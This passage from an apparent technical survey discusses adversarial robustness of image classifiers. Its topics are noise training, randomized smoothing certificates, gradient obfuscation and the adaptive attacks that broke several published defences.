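Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Natural pictures have most of their content at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it drowns out the fine detail first, and a network trained on it learns to rely on the low frequencies, which are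 the ones that fog and reduced contrast alter.

To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network made more errors than the other two. The explanation is incomplete, though, because training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog lowered its accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%.

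Adversarial training has a similar bias towards low frequencies, and its results on corrupted images are mixed. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested averaged 80.9% accuracy, almost the same as the noise-trained one, and also lost accuracy on fog and contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that training against ℓ2 attacks improved accuracy on every type of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. But on ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and one of them fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog.

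### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Although random noise is a weak attack, a network's error rate in noise contains information about how close its adversarial examples are. Ford and colleagues start from a linear classifier whose decision boundary lies at distance d from a picture. Noise moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The classifier makes an error whenever the move towards the boundary exceeds d. If this happens for a share μ of noisy copies, then

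$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so a classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1 has an error only 0.23 away. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture are typically 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. To keep the nearest error beyond 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget, the classifier could get no more than about one noisy copy in 3.5 million wrong.

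Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as near as the error rates in noise suggest, and their closeness doesn't require a strangely shaped decision boundary. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

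A theorem supports part of the argument. For any classifier that misclassifies a share μ of a picture's noisy copies, where μ is below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem limits the distance to an error from these noisy copies, but not from the original picture.

A network can resist small adversarial changes without being robust to noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding (ignoring faint pixels, as described in the last section), which makes the network highly nonlinear.

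The link also suggests an easy check on new defences, which is to measure their accuracy on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, and found that none improved accuracy on noisy images.

If noise errors and adversarial examples are closely related, removing the first should help with the second. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that it can on a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Without noise in training, adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed most of them, and those that remained were mostly difficult cases near the true boundary between classes. Real datasets are much smaller. One CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified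 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures, so many errors in noise remained.

### Noise-trained networks under attack

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed Gaussian noise augmentation, together with a different activation function, as a low-computation defence against adversarial examples. Within months, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that an existing, unmodified attack defeated it 100% of the time.

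Noise training does make attacks slightly harder. Rusak and colleagues attacked three ImageNet networks, using 200-step PGD for the ℓ∞ budget and another gradient attack for the ℓ2 budget:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

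Noise training raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by ten points without lowering clean accuracy. But the attack's budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change that small. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 16 times as large. The noise-trained network already gets most pictures wrong at 0.001, so it would have little or no accuracy left at 4/255.

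The gain was larger on MNIST, where noise training raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.8% to 73.6% at ε = 0.1. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 89.3% at ε = 0.3.

### Structured noise inside the network

Most random noise does little to defend a network because it points in directions that no attack would use. To avoid this, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded how an attack changed the values in the network's second layer. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer instead of to the picture, making it strongest in the directions that the attack had disturbed most. They froze the weights up to that layer and retrained the later weights on unaltered pictures. The noise stays on when the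 network makes predictions.

Under AutoPGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack) with a budget of ε = 0.16, accuracy was 33% with structured noise, 4% with unstructured noise of the same overall strength, and zero without noise. Stronger noise helped more against such attacks but lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The method also improved accuracy under some corruptions, such as from 30% to 64% under motion blur, but in most cases only when Preble and colleagues had shaped the noise using the same corruption.

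Adversarial training still did better than structured noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at ε = 0.1. Against weak and moderate attacks, plain Gaussian noise added to the input during training and prediction performed about as well as structured noise or better.

The attacks were probably too weak to show that even these gains are real. Attackers normally average gradients over many runs to account for the network's randomness, but Preble and colleagues used attacks from a standard software toolbox and don't describe any averaging. Omitting this step could also bias the comparison between the two kinds of noise. Structured noise is strongest in the directions an attack needs, so it may make the attacker's gradients less reliable than unstructured noise does without making the network harder to fool.

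## Can added noise guarantee that a prediction will not change?

Training on noise alone leaves a network open to attack, but also adding noise at prediction time can guarantee that small changes to a picture will not alter the prediction. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change within a certain ℓ2 distance can alter it. Two earlier papers had proved weaker versions of this guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible from the votes alone.

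### The vote and its radius

The method starts from a base classifier f, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when every number in the picture x receives its own random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

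$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16, more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The noisy copies themselves lie much further out, typically 27.7 from the original. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the base classifier may still get a nearby picture wrong when it sees that picture without noise.

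A fuller version of the formula also uses the runner-up's probability. If the winning class has a probability of 60% and no other class has more than 10%, the radius is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, so they used the simpler formula in their experiments.

### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

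Suppose an attacker changes the picture by a vector δ of length r. The noisy copies of the altered picture form a cloud of the same shape as the original picture's cloud, with its centre moved by r. The base classifier assigns the winning class to a share p of the original cloud, and the proof gives the smallest share of the new cloud that could receive that class.

The share shrinks most if the points that f assigns to the winning class are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The clouds differ only along the direction of δ, so these are the points that lie furthest back along it. The worst possible base classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. (This step uses an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) For that classifier, the share in the second cloud is

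$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ turns a value back into a probability. In the example, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the winner's share from 99% to 90.8% at worst, and an attack of length 1 can lower it to 62.8%. The share reaches 50% only at length 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used the same radius formula to estimate the distance to a deep network's nearest error. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because the linear case is the worst one. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it covers networks of any size or design.

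Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed answer that flips. A particular network may still be much more robust than its radius suggests.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute a deep network's exact vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

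1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the network assigns 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower limit is about 0.99, as in the example. An unlucky sample can make the limit too high, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, that is at most ten wrong certificates on average.

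Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the cap to only about 4.3σ.

Certification is slow. It took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Predicting without computing a radius needs fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain, because a change slightly shorter than the radius can bring the vote close to a tie.

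The guarantee also fails if the system discards some copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is unsure. Suppose it discards nine in ten, and 90% of the rest agree. The winner then has only 9% of all the copies, but the usual formula would use 90%. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) give a one-dimensional example in which the formula yields a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found answers that changed within the certified radius in a published system that filters by confidence. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again, and gives a radius of exactly 0.10 in their example.

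### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the largest radius that the vote can certify, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii.

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
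| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. At the usual budget of 0.5, the best of these models certifies 43% of the test pictures. The adversarially trained network of Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 84.86% at that budget, but a better attack could lower that figure.

All four models needed a base network trained on noisy pictures. An ordinary network is not trained on such pictures, so there is no reason to expect it to classify the noisy copies correctly, and a vote among its answers would be of little use. Cohen and colleagues trained each base network with the same σ that they used for the vote. Certified accuracy fell when the training and voting noise levels differed, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

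### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Noise augmentation teaches the base network to recognise noisy copies of the training pictures, but not noisy copies of attacked ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training for this purpose. Their attack targets the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. It looks for an altered picture x′ within the budget that maximises

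$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\xi_i)\right),$$

where F_y is the probability that the base network gives the correct class and ξ₁ to ξₘ are m samples of noise. Training then uses noisy copies of x′ with the original label.

The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it measures how well the smoothed classifier does as a whole. An earlier attack instead averaged the losses of the separate noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues had found it ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network also produced noticeably lower certified accuracy than the new method.

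On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly at a given noise level. Adversarial training makes the votes more lopsided here, and the theorem guarantees a larger radius when the margin is wider, although the training guarantees nothing by itself. It also takes more computing, because every attack step runs the network on m noisy copies. Salman and colleagues used up to eight copies and ten steps on CIFAR-10, but only one copy and at most two steps on ImageNet.

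### Removing the noise before classifying

A base classifier can also consist of two parts, a denoiser that cleans up the noisy copy and an ordinary classifier that labels the result. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this design with specially trained denoisers. It made existing classifiers certifiable without retraining, including online services whose weights are secret, but when the weights were secret it certified fewer pictures than Cohen and colleagues' method.

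Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, which is the kind that smoothing adds. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects a picture scaled by √αₜ plus noise with variance 1 − αₜ. The method therefore picks the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

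multiplies the noisy copy by √αₜ and runs the model once to estimate the clean picture. Generating a new picture takes many steps, but here a single step gave higher accuracy as well as saving time. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds a little fresh noise and so destroys information about the original.

On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. However, this comparison overstates the denoiser's contribution, because the classifier used with it was also much stronger than those in earlier work. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a 110-layer network like the one Cohen and colleagues used. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.2%, compared with 63.0% for the larger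 classifier and 43% for Cohen and colleagues. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the classifier, although the method does make it possible to use such classifiers without retraining them.

Denoising works less well at large radii, which need heavy noise, because the denoiser then estimates the noise poorly and returns pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier further on denoised pictures helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a gradient attack to find the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, then train on the resulting pictures.

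The next table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43% (66%) | 22% (66%) | 49% (67%) | 29% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Salman and colleagues | 57.6% (75.6%) | 38.3% (57.4%) | 56% (65%) | 37% (54%) | 20% (40%) |
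| Carlini and colleagues | 63.0% (88.1%) | 32.1% (77.0%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) | 74% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

The ImageNet results in the last row come from only 100 pictures, so they could easily be several points too high or too low. With the same classifier and random noise instead of the attack, certified accuracy was 68%, 49% and 22% at the three ImageNet radii.

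### A separate noise level for each picture

Some pictures remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single σ suits few of them well. But if the system chooses σ for each picture, the guarantee may not hold, because the theorem assumes that σ stays the same throughout the guaranteed region, and an attacker's change to the picture could alter the choice.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. A second smoothed classifier chooses a σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each picture by vote. This vote has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ cannot change. The main classifier then votes with the chosen σ, and the final guarantee is the smaller of the two radii. Each vote gets half of the permitted 0.1% chance of error. To train the second classifier, they computed each training picture's radius under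 all three noise levels, using 100 noisy copies at a time to save computing.

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive system outperformed the best earlier method that varied the noise, raising certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 39.15% to 45.27%. But a fixed σ of 0.5, which Sun and colleagues also tested, certified 49.46% at that radius and 38.20% at 0.75, where their own method certified 34.15%. The fixed σ achieved this without the extra training that their classifier had received. With the 10,000 copies they used, a fixed σ of 0.5 cannot certify radii above 1.6, and the adaptive system does better only beyond that point. The adaptive system is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs guarantees at both small and large radii from one model. It took 22.6 seconds per picture, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

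### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink

An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d numbers in a picture by ε, which moves it an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of only up to R/√d per number. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √3072 is about 55.4, so the radius of 1.16 in the first example covers changes of up to 0.021 per number, or about 5.4/255.

To cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, smoothing must certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1.75, or 25% with additional data. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Smoothing does better at small budgets. At 2/255, it certified 68.2% of pictures, more than any earlier certified defence in their comparison, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%.

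ImageNet is harder still. Its usual perturbation limit of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, no image can have a certified radius above 3.8, which covers perturbations of up to about 2.5/255.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. If every pixel becomes a block of four, averaging each block halves the noise, so the system can double σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ guarantee then stays the same, because √d has doubled too. This argument helps only if the classifier does not need the finer detail, which averaging removes.

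Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes. For example, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, but it also mentions a line of negative results about smoothing.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker promise

Most of the computation in smoothing comes from certifying each picture separately. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a quick check called a proxy certificate. The system adds noise to the picture once and accepts the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

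The threshold is chosen in advance using 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. The full certificate runs on each of these, and only the pictures it rejects count as possible false approvals. The threshold is then set as low as possible while keeping the rate of false approvals under attack to at most 5%. Choosing the predicted class still takes a vote of 50 copies, so each new picture needs 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

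On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, the saving in computing costs more certified accuracy as the radius grows:

| ℓ2 radius | Full certificate | Proxy certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | None |

The proxy fails at an attack length of 0.75 because the threshold has to allow for the attacker. To keep false approvals below 5% under such an attack, their rate on unattacked pictures would have to stay below about 0.08%. A few hundred pictures aren't enough to establish a rate that low. A more computationally intensive version of the calibration, with 20,000 noisy copies of each picture, does reach 0.75.

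The proxy's guarantee is also weaker than an ordinary certificate, which applies to one particular picture and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The proxy's 5% error rate is an average over future pictures and over the random choice of calibration pictures, so the rate can be higher for a rare class. The guarantee also holds only if the original pictures resemble those used for calibration. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit, as well as how to alter them, could concentrate on the kinds the proxy handles worst. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets.

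The proxy can also act as a first filter, so that the full certificate checks only the pictures the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved slightly more pictures than the full certificate alone and needed 829 runs per picture on average. It is only about 2.4 times faster, and it loses the stronger guarantee because the 5% error allowance still applies.

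## Why do random noise and dropped activations at prediction time fail against adaptive attacks?

Unlike randomized smoothing, many defences that add randomness at prediction time have no proof behind them, and their inventors judged them by whether attacks failed. Attacks often failed, but mainly because the randomness disrupted the gradients they followed. Altered pictures that fool the network still existed, about as close to the originals as before, and attackers who took the defence into account found them. Defences without randomness can also hide gradients, and attackers get past them in much the same way.

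### How a defence hides gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because of a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
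- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control, because the defence passes the picture through a network many times over.

Hiding a classifier's gradient can give it little protection. Suppose a classifier rounds every input number to the nearest tenth and then computes a linear score. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can ignore the rounding and push every number by 0.03 against the sign of its weight. If the numbers are evenly spread, about 30% of them cross a rounding threshold and their rounded values change by 0.1. The average change is therefore 0.03, the same as without rounding.

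### Substitution and averaging

Attackers have a general remedy for each of the first two kinds. For shattered gradients, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had taken the place of the troublesome step. If a step r barely changes the picture, as with rounding, the substitute can simply leave the picture alone. With f for the rest of the network, this gives

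$$\nabla_x f(r(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=r(x)}.$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. The attack still has to use the real step to compute the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute there as well, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

For stochastic gradients, attackers average over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

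$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Here r stands for the defence's random choices, and r₁ to rₙ are n separate draws. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign 54% of the time, an average of 100 runs 84%, and an average of 1,000 runs more than 99.9%. The attacker only needs to find a change that fools the network on most draws, which doesn't require guessing the next one.

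### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, choosing those that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their inventors' claims.

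One of the seven defences randomly resized each ImageNet picture and then padded it with black to a fixed size. A picture 299 pixels wide was resized to between 299 and 330 pixels and placed at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The inventors' strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy on pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. However, an attacker needs only a fresh sample of combinations at each step. Averaging over such samples lowered accuracy to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network all ten times they tested it.

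Another defence combined random and non-differentiable steps. One version deleted random pixels and filled them in again, and another rebuilt the image from small patches of unaltered images. The strongest versions had kept more than 60% accuracy, which the inventors attributed in large part to the attacker not knowing the random choices. An attack that averaged over those choices and substituted differentiable approximations for the non-differentiable steps reduced accuracy to 0%.

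Hidden gradients can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding writes each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the encoding lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which does not use the encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to resist stronger ones.

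### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) drew on game theory in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy is often to choose at random, so they made the network random. For every prediction, their method drops a new random selection of activations, the values that a layer passes to the next one. Unlike ordinary pruning, it removes no weights.

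The network repeatedly draws activations from a layer, with larger ones more likely to be drawn, and sets to zero any that it never draws. If a layer has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the network makes four draws, the activations survive with probabilities of 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. The network then divides each survivor by its survival probability. The smallest activation therefore becomes 2.9 about a third of the time and zero otherwise, which averages to its original value of 1.

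Dhillon and colleagues added random dropping of activations to a trained CIFAR-10 network without retraining it. Clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under a multi-step attack with a budget of four brightness levels, accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 31.0% for the plain network. But accuracy fell to 50.8% when they tested the defended network on pictures made by attacking the plain one. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so this result suggested that the defence was masking gradients. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the gap to the fact that attacking the random network directly is noisy and takes a lot of computation.

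Later in 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported an attack that reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They averaged gradients over ten runs and corrected a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero.

That result was unsound. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the attack had been run on Carlini's flawed copy of the defence. The real defence averages its output over many runs, but the copy used only one. To reach the published clean accuracy of about 83% with one run, the copy had to make twice as many draws per layer, so it dropped fewer activations. In the example above, doubling the draws raises the smallest activation's chance of surviving from 34% to 57%.

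Against a correct copy of the defence, which averaged 100 runs per prediction, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then repeated the check that had given the warning in the original paper, and found that pictures computed on the undefended network succeeded against the defended one 70% of the time.

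Dhillon and Carlini also used the check to design a better attack, which dropped activations when computing the network's output but not when computing the gradient. This is the substitution method applied to a random step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The defence was therefore as weak as the 2018 study had concluded, although that study's experiment had not shown it. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had published their code. They also warn that a poor substitute often makes an attack weaker.

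### Hidden gradients without randomness

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) deliberately hides gradients with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.52, the output becomes 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0. Jumps like this occur everywhere, and the gradient describes only the slope between them.

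Square Attack compares scores before and after a change to the input, so it can exploit a jump that a gradient misses. This reduced the defence's accuracy on RobustBench to 7.40%. An adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same activation function, even though that network also used adversarial training. They found that many defences combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as thermometer encoding.

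*MeanSparse* (2024) hides much less. It adds a step before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. For each channel (the output of one filter), the step uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training pictures and changes a value h as follows:

$$h \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |h-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The step is meant to block small variations around the mean that an attacker could exploit, but it is also flat in that range, so no gradient passes through it. Its apparent gain on the CIFAR-10 record-holder therefore disappeared under an attack that used a smooth substitute, which left 73.10% accuracy, compared with 73.71% without the step. Nearly all the robustness survives because it comes from the original network's adversarial training. The step appears to contribute nothing and may do slight harm.

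RobustBench has a similar case in which the attacker needed no substitute function. One defence attached a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network and reached 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding attacks computed on the original network lowered the defence's accuracy to 64.20%.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other alterations, and feeds them all to one network together. Small classifiers predict the class from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan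 reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

They also had seemingly independent evidence of robustness. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size altered a blank image to make the network classify it as "cat", the result had cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often show this property, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

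Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found two signs of masking. First, the loss around a picture was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random choices. Second, when they retrained the final layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the attack from the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time.

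They then built a stronger attack in stages. It used gradients from a copy of the defence with CrossMax replaced by a plain average of the layers' scores, then tried the resulting images on the real defence. Each row below adds to the previous one, starting from PGD.

| Attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
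| Computed on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

When a picture counted as broken if either this attack or a second one succeeded, accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 pictures from each dataset, so these figures could be off by several points, but the drop is far larger than that. Replacing CrossMax made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10, so the randomness was only part of what had stopped AutoAttack. Evidently, a network can have gradients that look meaningful to a person without being robust.

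The first version of this attack also had a programming error, which let the changes grow to ten times the permitted budget. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. The corrected evaluation saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

### When the attacker can only send queries

An attacker who has the network's weights can easily average over many runs. Randomness might be more useful against someone attacking an online service, who may have to pay for every run and becomes easier to notice with more queries.

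Square Attack changes a random square of the picture and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the runner-up shrinks. Noise in the scores makes the attack keep some useless changes and reject some useful ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) adds this noise after the network has made its prediction. It multiplies all the class scores by a random positive number m, which leaves their order unchanged and so does not reduce accuracy. If one class is three times as likely as another, m = 0.5 makes it look 1.7 times as likely, and m = 10 makes it look about 59,000 times as likely.

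The table gives Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded within 10,000 queries.

| Defence | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 10,000 queries, averaging ten per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 56.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 57.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
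| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 43.1% | 42.5% |

Averaging helps when the number of attack steps is fixed, but it uses ten times as many queries. Using those queries for more steps worked at least as well, although the middle column comes from a different sample of pictures. Randomness makes these attacks need more queries, but most still succeeded against input noise within 10,000 queries.

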